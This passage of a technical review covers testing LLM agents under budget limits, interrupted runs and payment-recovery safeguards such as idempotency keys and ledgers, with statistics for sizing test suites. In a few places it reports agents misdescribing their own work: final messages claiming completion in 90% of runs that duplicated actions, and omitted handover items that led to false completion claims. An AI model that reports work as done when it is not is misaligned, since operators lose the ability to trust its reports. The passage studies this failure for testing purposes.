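score = 1 − (width of the range ÷ true remaining cost), but never less than 0

If the agent needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 0 to 5,000 also contains the right answer but scores 0, because it is too wide to be useful for planning.

The best combination of model and environment produced a range containing the true cost only 50.2% of the time. In every environment, every model underestimated the cost more often than it overestimated it. Success at the task was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimates. In the research environment, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 answered more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

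The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of this optimism may have been reasonable. Lin and colleagues labelled the turns by how the run ended, so a prediction of success early in a failed run counted as wrong. But an agent that fails a task half the time because of bad luck in a late step isn't wrong to call the task feasible at the start. This objection is weaker near the end of a run, and it doesn't explain why the cost estimates were too low in runs that succeeded.

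The predictions were good enough to be useful. If the harness had stopped each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. These savings don't include the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn, which the replays kept separate. For an agent with side effects, the timing of the stop also matters. Stopping the booking agent after its search saves tokens without risk, but stopping it right after the charge causes the failure that the budget test is meant to detect.

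### Dividing one budget among several tasks

An agent that serves six customers on one daily quota must also decide how to divide it, because whatever it uses on the first customer is unavailable for the sixth. *R³-Bench* tests this kind of decision by giving each model six problems at once, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget for all of them. In the version with tools, the budget is a number of actions, and the agent can see how many it has left.

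Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times per level, and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. They compared this ideal division with what the models achieved in 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget. The ideal division did better in 71 and equally well in the other.

This gap is partly an effect of the method. The ideal division is based on success rates the agent couldn't have known, and on the budget levels that did best in samples of only five runs. The best result in such a small sample is often due to luck, so the calculated score is probably too high.

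A simpler comparison, which gives each problem one sixth of the budget, beat three of the six models in the setting with no tools and a budget of 80% of their usual consumption. This comparison is also generous, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the separate attempts succeeded with low enough consumption, while the model under test had only one attempt. Its result is therefore closer to pass@k than to the average success rate.

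The trajectories provide better evidence that the models divided their budgets badly. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that the ideal division would have solved but the agent missed. At 20% of normal consumption, the agent most often missed them because it had spent its budget on other problems. At 80%, agents more often stopped after making partial progress. They also gave three models fixed rules for dividing the budget during a run. In six of nine combinations of model and subject, at least one rule did better than the model's own choices. No rule worked best in every subject, so an owner would have to test several on the real workload.

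### Training agents to stay within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave models with 4 and 9 billion parameters their total and remaining budget at every turn. Without further training, the models still struggled to finish tasks within budget. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which a larger allowance of tool calls did not by itself improve a search agent. Telling large models their remaining budget could help them use the additional calls when they also had strategies for planning and checking their work.

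Lamb and colleagues then trained the small models with rewards that depended on both success and spending. Penalising overspending was clearly more effective than training on success alone. The trained models adjusted their spending to the difficulty of the task and to the stated budget, even when they had not seen that budget in training.

Agents trained with a penalty that rose smoothly as they went further over budget most often had the highest success rate within a given budget. Agents trained with a fixed penalty of −1 for going over budget, whether or not they completed the task, generally kept to their budgets best. This makes sense because a failure within budget earns 0 under the fixed penalty, so an agent that is unsure whether it can finish within budget does better to give up.

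A tester should therefore report success within the budget separately from compliance with it, just as a tool-removal test needs two error rates. The booking agent's owner might accept a few lost bookings in exchange for better compliance, because running out of budget after the charge does harm that stopping after the search does not.

Each model learned to manage only one kind of budget in one environment, although some of the improvement carried over to a new benchmark. An agent trained to save steps may write longer replies at each step, so its owner should still test it under a token limit.

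### When a limit changes the score

Most benchmarks limit steps, tokens or time, so their scores depend on both whether the agent can do the task and whether it can finish within the limit. Suppose one booking agent succeeds in 95% of unlimited runs but usually needs 12 calls, and another succeeds in 80% and needs 5. The second will score far higher with a limit of 8 calls, but lower with a limit of 30.

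*Agent in a Bottle* shows how much this can matter with recent models. Each agent had to label millions of records, such as product listings, with an allowance of 5 million tokens and 10 hours. Asking the model about every record would have far exceeded the allowance, so the agents had to build something that used less of it, such as a small program or a small trained model. They had tools for checking how much remained and were told in the instructions that the harness would stop them at the limit.

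Of the 60 runs, 21 reached the token limit, and 8 of those delivered no usable output file. GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one of its runs, a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned the need to watch the budget. The agent then started a program that sent thousands of records to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Checking the remaining budget between steps does not prevent a single step from using all of it.

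Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the limit still stated but no longer enforced. The table gives some of the average scores, and compares the new ones with the score of the same model when it labels records one at a time:

| Model and task | Limit enforced | Limit not enforced | New score as a share of the one-at-a-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | More than 100% |
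| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product attributes | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Uninformative answers score 0.500 on text detection, so the enforced limit made GPT 5.6 Sol look unable to do the task at all. In most cases, however, removing the limit didn't raise scores to the level the same model reached working one record at a time. With the limit enforced, 48 of the 60 runs scored below the likely range for that one-at-a-time work, and 47 still did with the new runs included.

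The reruns probably exaggerate the effect of the limit, because Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the 21 runs that had hit it, including the eight that delivered nothing. A second attempt at those runs would probably have gone better on average even with the limit in place. Repeating them with the limit enforced would show how much of the improvement came from removing it.

Agents also failed with plenty of budget left. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 records of a file, ignored a notice that there were more, labelled those 49 and declared the task complete. It had used about 1% of its token budget. A tester who saw only the low score might have raised the budget, which can't help an agent that stops too early.

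Tool design also affects how quickly an agent reaches its limit. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied 142 failed runs of the older models GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. It treats running out of turns or tokens as a separate category of failure, alongside failing to find information and failing to use it properly. Its remedy is to bundle calls that usually follow each other, leaving the model unchanged. In the retail tasks, for instance, agents always needed a customer's order history after the profile, so one call could return both. If the booking agent's owner combined the confirmation and the email in one tool, a limit of four calls would be enough for the whole task.

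Testers should report a capability score with the budget limit, the share of runs that reached it, and the score at a second, larger limit. If the score rises with the larger limit, the original score measured how efficiently the agent used its budget as well as its ability. If the score stays the same and few runs reach either limit, testers can look for causes of failure other than the budget.

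## What happens when a run stops halfway?

A run can stop after only some of its side effects have happened, for example because the budget runs out, the harness crashes or the connection drops. Testers call this partial execution. In a booking task, the card, the seat and the booking record stay in whatever state the run left them, and a later run or a person has to finish the job or undo it.

The main difficulty is that the agent can't tell whether a request never arrived or only its reply was lost, as happened with the payment in the first section. All three ways to continue from there are risky. If the agent sends the charge again, the customer may pay twice. If it moves on, it may confirm a flight that nobody has paid for. If it orders a refund to be safe, the payment service may refund £88 it never took.

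### Where the run can stop

| The run stops | State of the card | What the next run should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness sends the charge | Not charged | Charge the card |
| After sending, but before the service executes the request | Not charged yet | Find out whether the request can still go through |
| After the service executes the request, but before its reply arrives | Charged | Find the charge and confirm the booking |
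| After the reply arrives, but before the harness records it | Charged | Find the charge and confirm the booking |

If the harness logs each charge before sending it, the cases in the last three rows all leave the same log entry, a charge with no known result. If it logs nothing until the reply arrives, all four cases look the same after a restart, and the next run may have no indication that a charge exists.

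If a service hasn't executed a payment request, the request may be lost, or the charge may still go through a minute later. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls the delayed case a late commit. It is the hardest case to recover from because an agent that checks too early sees no charge.

A run can also stop in the middle of a single call. If the owner combines the confirmation and the email in one tool to save calls, the tool can fail after confirming but before sending the email.

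### How to simulate each stop

The most realistic way to stop a run is to kill the harness. The tester marks points in the harness's code, such as just before it sends the charge and just after the reply arrives, and makes the process exit at one of them without cleaning up. The simulated payment service has to run as a separate process so that it survives the crash. The tester then restarts the harness the way its owner would.

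This also tests how the harness rebuilds the conversation. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks lasting many hours, saves the transcript after every turn and gives it back to the model on restart. Before restoring it, *ResearchGym* removes any unfinished calls at the end to avoid confusing the model. Removing them would be dangerous for the booking agent, because an unfinished call may be the only sign that the harness sent a charge.

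The fault injector simulates a lost reply by passing the charge request to the service, waiting until the service has taken the money, then discarding the reply and returning a timeout to the agent. In comparison runs, it returns the same timeout without passing the request on. The two error messages must be identical so that the agent has to check whether the charge went through and can't tell from the wording. To simulate a late commit, the injector returns the timeout first and delivers the request 90 seconds later.

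The injector can also deliver one request twice and return a normal reply. The agent receives no error, so this mainly tests whether the payment service recognises a repeated request.

Finally, the tester can start a fresh agent in a half-finished state, with the seat held and the card charged but no booking made. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, keeps the state and the new agent's model fixed and changes only the information the new agent gets about the earlier work. The tester could give the new booking agent the whole log, a log that ends just before the charge, a note from the earlier agent, or only the customer's original request.

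The notes an agent leaves for its successor need their own test. In *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent moved database tables one at a time and discovered a setting that it had to keep using. When it chose for itself what to write in its note, it sometimes left out a fact that could not be recovered later, and it did this more often when the history was longer. Listing the facts that the note must contain is safer. The booking agent's note should include the flight, the fare, the hold's expiry time and the status of every charge.

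None of the booking agent's five tools can look up a payment, so the tester has to either add a tool that lists charges and bookings or accept a handover to a person as the best possible result.

### How to score the result

As in the other tests, the oracle reads the payment service and the airline's database, but here it needs the history of charges as well as the final balance. If the agent charges the card twice and then refunds one payment, the final balance is correct, but the customer went without that money until the refund.

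Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, defines the main results by comparing what happened at the target system with what the runtime (the part of the harness that carries out actions) recorded:

| Result | Definition | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action has more than one effect | Two charges for one ticket |
| Lost effect | The record shows a completed action, but the target shows no effect | The record says "paid", but there is no charge |
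| Orphaned effect | The target shows an effect, but the record has no final entry for it | A charge whose entry still says "sent" |
| Ambiguous outcome | The runtime can't tell whether the effect happened | "Charge status unknown" |
| Unresolved state | The action is still open after an attempt to recover | The restarted run ends without settling the charge |
| Completed recovery | A restart reaches the correct end without human help | One charge and one booking |

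Testers should report duplicate charges and completed recoveries together, because an agent that always stops after a lost reply never charges twice but also completes no recoveries. It also makes sense to keep a separate count of unresolved cases that the agent reported honestly, because a person can settle those.

An agent can also get a good result from a bad decision. Suppose a charge times out and the list of payments is empty. The charge may have failed for good, still be in progress, or have gone through without appearing in the list yet. If the agent charges again, the customer pays once in the first case and twice in the other two. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore records the agent's decision once and replays it in every situation that fits what the agent saw. It counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that it will ignore a repeat, or if reliable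 evidence shows that the original request has ended and can't take effect later.

An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the interruption. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, pair each interrupted run with a normal run of the same task and calculate:

conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeds

In the main experiment, which used two small Llama models, the normal run succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 1,124 of those, so the conditional recovery rate was 47%.

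### Keys, ledgers, reconciliation and compensation

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Cancelling a booking is naturally idempotent, but charging a card is not. The harness can make a charge behave idempotently by attaching an idempotency key, a unique code that the payment service stores. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without charging the card again.

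The key only works if the retry uses the same one, which depends on how the harness creates it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the harness restarts under a new identity or in a later window, the key changes and the customer could pay twice. Sah and colleagues calculate the key from the task and the call's arguments, so it stays the same after a restart. However, two identical charges in the same task would also get the same key, which is wrong if the customer wants to buy two £88 tickets separately. It is safer for the harness to create a key for each intended charge and save it before the first attempt. Services may also delete keys after a while, so a key doesn't protect a run that resumes too late.

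An action ledger is a lasting record of what the harness intends to do and what it has finished. Before sending the charge, the harness saves an entry with the amount and the key, and after the reply it marks the entry as complete. After a restart, the harness can find a charge that was never marked complete, but the ledger alone can't show whether the customer paid. The owner also has to decide how strongly the record should influence the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) distinguishes showing the agent a checklist, giving it a directive at each turn, and adding a gate that refuses bookings that conflict with the record.

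Reconciliation means checking the outside system to find out what happened. If the restarted agent finds the £88 charge, it can mark the entry as complete and confirm the booking. If it finds nothing, the charge may still be processing. The agent also has to check what else changed while it was down. If the hold has expired and the seat is gone, the agent shouldn't confirm the booking just because the payment succeeded.

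A compensating action, such as a refund, reverses an effect as far as possible. It helps when the agent can't complete the booking, but only if the agent has detected the charge. It also can't restore everything, since the customer may have had another payment declined before the refund arrived. The refund itself can also stop halfway.

### What each safeguard contributes

Xu measured the effects of these safeguards by building a runtime with all of them except compensating actions and then removing some. The experiment had ten classes of fault:

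- invalid permission for an action;
- a crash after the runtime reserves an action in its ledger;
- a crash while the action is under way but before it takes effect;
- a lost or delayed reply after the effect;
- a crash after the effect but before the ledger entry is complete;
- a failure to save the evidence of what happened;
- a failure to complete the ledger entry;
- a pause or sudden stop;
- a repeated request;
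- tampering with the saved evidence.

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The counts below are for each platform.

The full runtime repeated an effect in 0 of 200 crash and replay cases. Three simpler versions, which had no ledger or protection against repeats, each did so in 117 of the same cases. Xu left out another 100 cases because nothing confirmed that their fault, a lost or delayed reply, had occurred. After seeing the first results, Xu designed a supplementary experiment that confirmed the faults. In it, the full runtime repeated an effect in 0 of 100 trials and each simpler version did so in 66 of 100.

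The 34 trials without a duplicate all involved the same kind of operation, which changed a case's state only if the case was still in the expected state. Once the first request had changed the state, the target rejected the second. A payment service could give similar protection by accepting a charge only if the booking is still unpaid. In other trials, the repeated operation set a ticket to the value it already had. Xu counted this as a duplicate although the final value was correct, so the count doesn't measure harm.

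Removing parts of the full runtime shows that preventing duplicates and recovering are different things:

| | Full runtime | Without the ledger | Without reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effects | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 200 |
| Orphaned effects | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 | 100 of 100 |
| Ambiguous outcomes | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Completed recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 | 0 of 100 |

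The last figure comes from the Linux part of the supplementary experiment, and the totals differ because they cover different sets of faults. Without reconciliation, the runtime still avoided duplicates, but in all 100 cases where it crashed after the action took effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A booking agent in this position wouldn't charge the customer twice, but it couldn't tell them whether they had paid. The version without the ledger lacked four related features, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

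The safeguards made the runtime slower. In trials without faults, the full runtime handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version, at 3.0 against 20.6 on Windows and 42 against 319 on Linux. This may not matter much for the booking agent, because the median delay on Windows rose by only about 0.09 seconds, although the slowest 5% of operations took at least 1.3 seconds longer. Median storage use was about 10 kilobytes per action.

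The full runtime also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu caused evidence saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. An owner has to choose between leaving actions unresolved and finishing bookings without a reliable record.

These results cover one runtime and a target that the same author controlled. The paper is a single-author preprint without peer review, and its code and full records are not public. The 7,513 trials are far from independent because they reused 96 saved model responses to 24 invented cases, which contained only 42 distinct actions. The matching counts on Windows and Linux show that the same program behaved consistently on two machines. No model ran during the trials, so they tested only the runtime, not whether a model would make good decisions after an interruption.

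### What the tools would have to offer

Reconciliation and keys both work only if the outside service supports them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) argues that tools often don't give agents enough information or control to recover safely, even when every call works as designed. In one example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

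They list eight ways in which the outside world can end up inconsistent with the task:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| An action happens twice | The agent pays an invoice again after losing the first reply |
| A necessary action is missing | The agent completes an order on the assumption that its payment worked |
| The agent reverses an action that may not have happened | It refunds a payment without checking that it took one |
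| An effect survives a cancelled task | The non-refundable flight |
| An action happens too early | A job offer goes out before a manager rejects the candidate |
| An action relies on something that later disappears | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent then cancels |
| Two agents' actions conflict | Both publish incompatible changes to the same file |
| An outsider reacts before the reversal | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws |

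The first three rows match the booking agent's three risky choices after a lost reply. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no procedure can both settle the task and rule out all these errors unless the tool provides a reliable way to find out what happened, such as a status check, a lasting receipt or a retry that returns the original result. Waiting avoids a wrong choice but leaves the task unfinished.

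They identify three more limits. Without a coordinator, an agent has no general way to repair conflicts between irreversible actions. A reversal can't undo what outsiders have already done in response. An agent also can't make several irreversible actions in different systems succeed or fail together unless those systems cooperate. The booking agent faces this last problem whenever it charges a card at one company and confirms a seat at another. A seat hold that expires by itself reduces the damage, because an interrupted run doesn't block the seat forever.

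Trofimov and Novikov also examined the labels on 98,291 Model Context Protocol tools. The protocol has a label for whether repeating a call is safe, but no standard label for an idempotency key, a status check or a way to undo the action. About 74% of the tools set at least one of the four available labels. But a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, and 47% of the rest set no labels. The census didn't call any of the tools, so some may offer better protection than their labels indicate. The paper leaves formal proofs of its four limits to future work. It also ran no agents, so it shows which errors are possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often they occur.

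### How live models deal with uncertain actions

Few studies make a live model inspect and finish half-done work. Li's is the largest, with nine models and 25,930 runs on simulated services such as payments, email and support tickets. The agent's instructions in each task were to perform every action exactly once.

After a simple lost reply, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had happened, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the original request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 68%. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent saw no error and only a key sent in advance could have prevented the duplicate.

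Checking fails for late commits because the agent checks before the commit is visible. Suppose a charge takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it, and the list of payments is two minutes out of date, so the charge appears in the list after 210 seconds. If the agent's request times out after 30 seconds and the agent then waits two minutes, it checks the list at 150 seconds, finds nothing and charges again.

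Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem in general. If the original request never arrives, the agent can finish the task only by sending it again, say after ten minutes. If the original is only delayed, and its effect appears after those ten minutes, the agent has seen the same evidence, so it also sends the request again and the customer pays twice. A known limit on the delay would solve the problem, because the agent could wait that long and then check.

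Li also tested delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Procedure | Every action done exactly once | Average simulated time per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| The harness waits 5 minutes, then checks | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| The harness waits 1 hour, then checks | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys and the harness attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

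Using keys prevented more duplicates than waiting an hour and took far less time. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late commit caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Giving an agent a way to check whether an action already went through can do harm if the check returns outdated answers. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't, for which they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always answered truthfully, so the advantage of asking would be smaller with a slow or careless one.

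Automatic retries in the harness reduced the share of runs that did every action exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated actions before the model could check whether they had already gone through. The owner of the booking agent should turn off automatic retries for the charge unless the charge carries a key.

Removing the instruction to act exactly once also raised the duplicate rate for late commits, from 58% to 71%. Testers should give the agent the same instructions it will have in real use, because an extra reminder in the test can make it look more careful than it is. The agents' final messages were little help in finding duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

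Sah and colleagues show that recovery depends on when the fault occurs. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with a procedure that resends any failed call up to three times. The conditional recovery rate was 78% when the fault came before the action took effect, but 21% when it came after the effect and before the reply. When all the services recognised repeated requests by their keys, recovery after a lost reply reached 97%.

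Faults in the middle of an action were much harder to recover from. On four tasks where one call ran several steps, neither plain retries nor keys recovered any cases. Checking before retrying recovered 26% of cases, all on one task. On another task, the interrupted attempt left a lock on a code repository, and the retry failed because nothing had removed the lock. To recover, an agent must be able to detect the problem and have the permission and a tool to fix it.

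The way a harness describes keys can also affect which one the model uses. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key for a timed-out request together with a second, invalid one. Luna used the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, used the correct key every time. The test covered only four software tasks and turned off the models' written reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The result suggests that the harness, not the model, should attach the key.

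Work on handovers between models comes closest to resuming a half-finished booking. In *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a cheaper model begins a task and a stronger one takes over. In the paper's main example, the first model has paid an invoice but hasn't sent the receipt, so the second must send the receipt without paying again. Across five benchmarks, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 69.6% of tasks alone. When it took over directly from GPT-5.4-mini, the average was 58.9%, about the same as when GPT-5.4-mini worked alone.

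The average rose to 70.8% when the harness listed what was already done and what remained, then checked the successor's whole plan against that list before allowing any changes. The check depends on a complete list, but in an audit the lists contained 62 of the 68 changes they should have included. Two of the six omissions led to false claims of completion.

These were planned handovers, in which the successor received reliable records of the earlier actions. Two other studies of interruptions are less relevant, because neither leaves it unclear whether an action such as a payment went through. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can return to unfinished tasks, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web agents with new instructions.

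None of these live-model studies kills the harness after a reply arrives but before the harness records the result, and then asks a model to continue. Sah and colleagues include this crash point in their classification but couldn't reproduce it faithfully in their harness. They also didn't test faults during a compensating action, such as a refund that stops halfway. The booking agent's owner would have to build both tests. The crash test needs pairs of runs with the same incomplete log, one in which the card was charged and one in which it wasn't, because an agent that always assumes the payment succeeded would pass the charged runs without checking.

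## How are the tests combined into a suite, and how large must it be?

After designing the six tests, a tester still has to decide what order to run them in, which to combine and how many runs each one needs. The number of runs depends mainly on the smallest loss of reliability the owner wants to detect. About 60 runs per condition are enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70%, but detecting a fall to 85% takes nearly 700.

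### The order of work

Before running the agent, the tester has to know that every task can be solved. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* recommends including a program that solves every task automatically. For the booking agent, this is a short script that searches, holds, charges, confirms and emails. If the script fails, the problem is in the test environment or the oracle, and no agent could have passed.

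The tester then runs the agent several times on each task without changing anything. These baseline runs measure the success rate and how much it normally varies, and every later comparison depends on both.

The next step is to apply each perturbation separately to the same tasks. Strands Agents suggests also varying the severity, for example by corrupting 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100% of the values in a flight search, to see whether the agent gets worse gradually or suddenly. Testers can use fewer runs by starting with the most severe level and skipping the milder ones if the agent handles it. This works for timeouts but not for silent faults, because an agent may notice when every value is corrupted and still miss a single wrong fare.

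Combinations come last, because the results for single changes help to explain a failure under two.

### What a full grid costs

Suppose the suite has 50 tasks and seven conditions: the baseline, reordered inputs, a missing tool, an explicit fault, a silent fault, a tight budget and an interrupted run. Running each task eight times under each condition takes 50 × 7 × 8 = 2,800 runs. Testing every combination of the six changes would take 64 conditions and 25,600 runs.

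The price of a run varies widely, so a tester should measure the cost of a few baseline runs before planning the rest. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run with a leading model, so a check with 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper's own experiments used simpler tasks, and 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each. At these prices, the 2,800 runs would cost anywhere from $84 to $42,000.

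Pairwise testing is a standard way to shrink such a grid in software engineering. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as covering every combination of two settings but not every combination of three or more. For six changes that are each on or off, it needs only the baseline and five other conditions, each with three or four changes. With 50 tasks and eight repeats, this takes 2,400 runs instead of 25,600 for the full grid.

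Pairwise testing is better for finding failures than for measuring their causes, because each run combines several changes. One change can also hide another. For example, a run that reaches its budget limit early never gets to the planned crash. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which applies the method to questions about images, therefore judges a reduced suite by the failures it finds as well as the combinations it covers.

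### Which changes to combine

Combinations are most useful when one change makes it harder to recover from another. Suppose the booking agent has a limit of four calls that it doesn't know about. If its tools all work, it books the flight but runs out of calls before sending the email. If the first search times out and there is no limit, it searches again and finishes. With both the limit and the timeout, it uses its four calls on the failed search, the second search, the hold and the charge, so the customer has paid but has no booking.

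*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* shows how strongly faults and budgets can interact. It compared a program that simply retries failed steps with one that chooses a remedy for each kind of fault. With one recovery attempt per task, the first succeeded in 85.3% of runs and the second in 94.0%. With five attempts, the figures were 99.2% and 100%, so a test with a generous budget would have found almost no difference between the programs. The experiment used no language model, so it shows how the recovery rules work but not how a model would use them.

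The order of tasks in a request can change how an agent responds to a missing tool. If the email tool is missing and the request begins with "Email me an itinerary", the agent may give up at once, whereas it might complete the booking if the email came last. The booking is possible in either order, so the tester can compare how often the agent completes it.

To recognise an interaction between two conditions, the tester needs to know what success rate to expect if they act independently. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of baseline runs, 81% with timeouts and 72% with a tight budget. Timeouts multiply the baseline rate by 0.9 and the tight budget multiplies it by 0.8, so the expected rate with both is 0.90 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. A measured rate of 40% would suggest that each condition makes the other's effect worse.

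In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found that the results of testing changes one at a time did not explain the failures under combined changes. They tested seven models on single tool calls and compared the success rate under two changes at once with the rate under the more harmful change alone. They warn that a higher rate under both changes doesn't mean the agent has become more robust. The success rate may already have been too low to fall further, or an explicit error may have alerted the agent to a problem it would otherwise have missed.

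Measuring the interaction between two changes precisely takes many runs, because it compares four conditions instead of two and needs about twice as many runs in each for an effect of a given size. Looking for a harmful result that neither change causes alone, such as a charge without a booking, often takes fewer runs.

An owner who can't run every condition can start with one change to each part of the agent's input. Xu and colleagues found that changes to the same part, such as the user's request, had more similar effects across tasks than changes of the same type to different parts. Changes to each part affected a distinct set of tasks, so a suite that leaves out a part will miss some of these effects.

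### A worked case: ReliabilityBench

Gupta's benchmark ReliabilityBench combines three of these dimensions in a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k over the tasks. Here k is the number of runs that must all succeed, ε is the strength of the changes to the request, and λ is the intensity of the faults. For example, R(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the average chance of succeeding twice in a row when the request is lightly reworded and about 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong.

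The experiment tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks at three levels of ε and two levels of λ. It used the ReAct agent design, which alternates reasoning and tool calls, and the Reflexion design, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. Each combination was run twice, giving 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

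The paper reports percentages, but its design allows a reader to recover the counts:

| Comparison | Published rates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original requests and medium changes | 96.88% and 88.12% | 155 and 141 of 160 |
| GPT-4o, original requests and medium changes | 95.0% and 88.75% | 152 and 142 of 160 |
| ReAct and Reflexion (Gemini), medium changes | 90.0% and 86.3% | 72 and 69 of 80 |
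| Mixed faults and rate limits only | 96.25% and 93.75% | 77 and 75 of 80 |

The paper's main result is the fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, a difference of 14 runs. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference that large in well under 1% of experiments. But each task contributed eight runs at each level, so two tasks that always failed after the change could account for the whole fall. The medium level adds irrelevant details and corrections to the request, and one badly written correction could change a task's correct answer. The result is good evidence that something went wrong with some of these 20 tasks, though it is only weak evidence about requests in general.

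The counts also show that the 160 "baseline" runs include 80 with faults. The comparison therefore measures the effect of changing the request, averaged over runs with and without faults, not the drop from undisturbed conditions.

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but only two more runs failed with rate limits than with mixed faults. Out of 80 runs for each type of fault, 79 succeeded with only timeouts, 78 with only partial responses, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with only rate limits. If the type of fault made no difference, chance would still spread the 11 failures at least this unevenly in more than 40% of such experiments. Confirming a real difference between the success rates for mixed faults (96.25%) and rate limits (93.75%) would take about 1,200 runs of each type. The claim that mixed faults partly cancel out rests on the same two-run difference.

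The simpler ReAct design may be better under stress, as the paper also claims, but the difference in the table is three runs. All 1,280 runs cost less than $10, so a much larger experiment would have been affordable.

### The same tasks and the same faults

Comparing two agents fairly requires giving them the same tasks and the same faults. Otherwise, one agent may seem more reliable only because its payment calls happened to work.

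The main experiment in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* compared five recovery methods on 100 tasks at six fault rates, with three random seeds, for 9,000 runs. The paper describes the fault schedules as matched, but its random seed also depends on the method's name, so two methods can meet different faults at the same step of the same task. With 1,800 runs per method, most of these differences should average out, so they probably don't explain why targeted recovery succeeded in 98.8% of runs and simple retries in 94.5%. They could explain a gap of that size in a suite with 50 runs per agent.

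Leaving the agent's name out of the calculation fixes this, but it is better to schedule each fault for an event that both agents reach, such as the first search.

The tasks also have to be hard enough to reveal a difference. In the same paper's follow-up with a live model, all three recovery methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so the results give little evidence of which is better.

### How many runs it takes to detect a difference

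To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the tester needs about this many independent runs in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size in four of five experiments. For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 683.

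| Fall in the success rate | Independent runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 59 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 |
| 90% to 85% | 683 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,839 |

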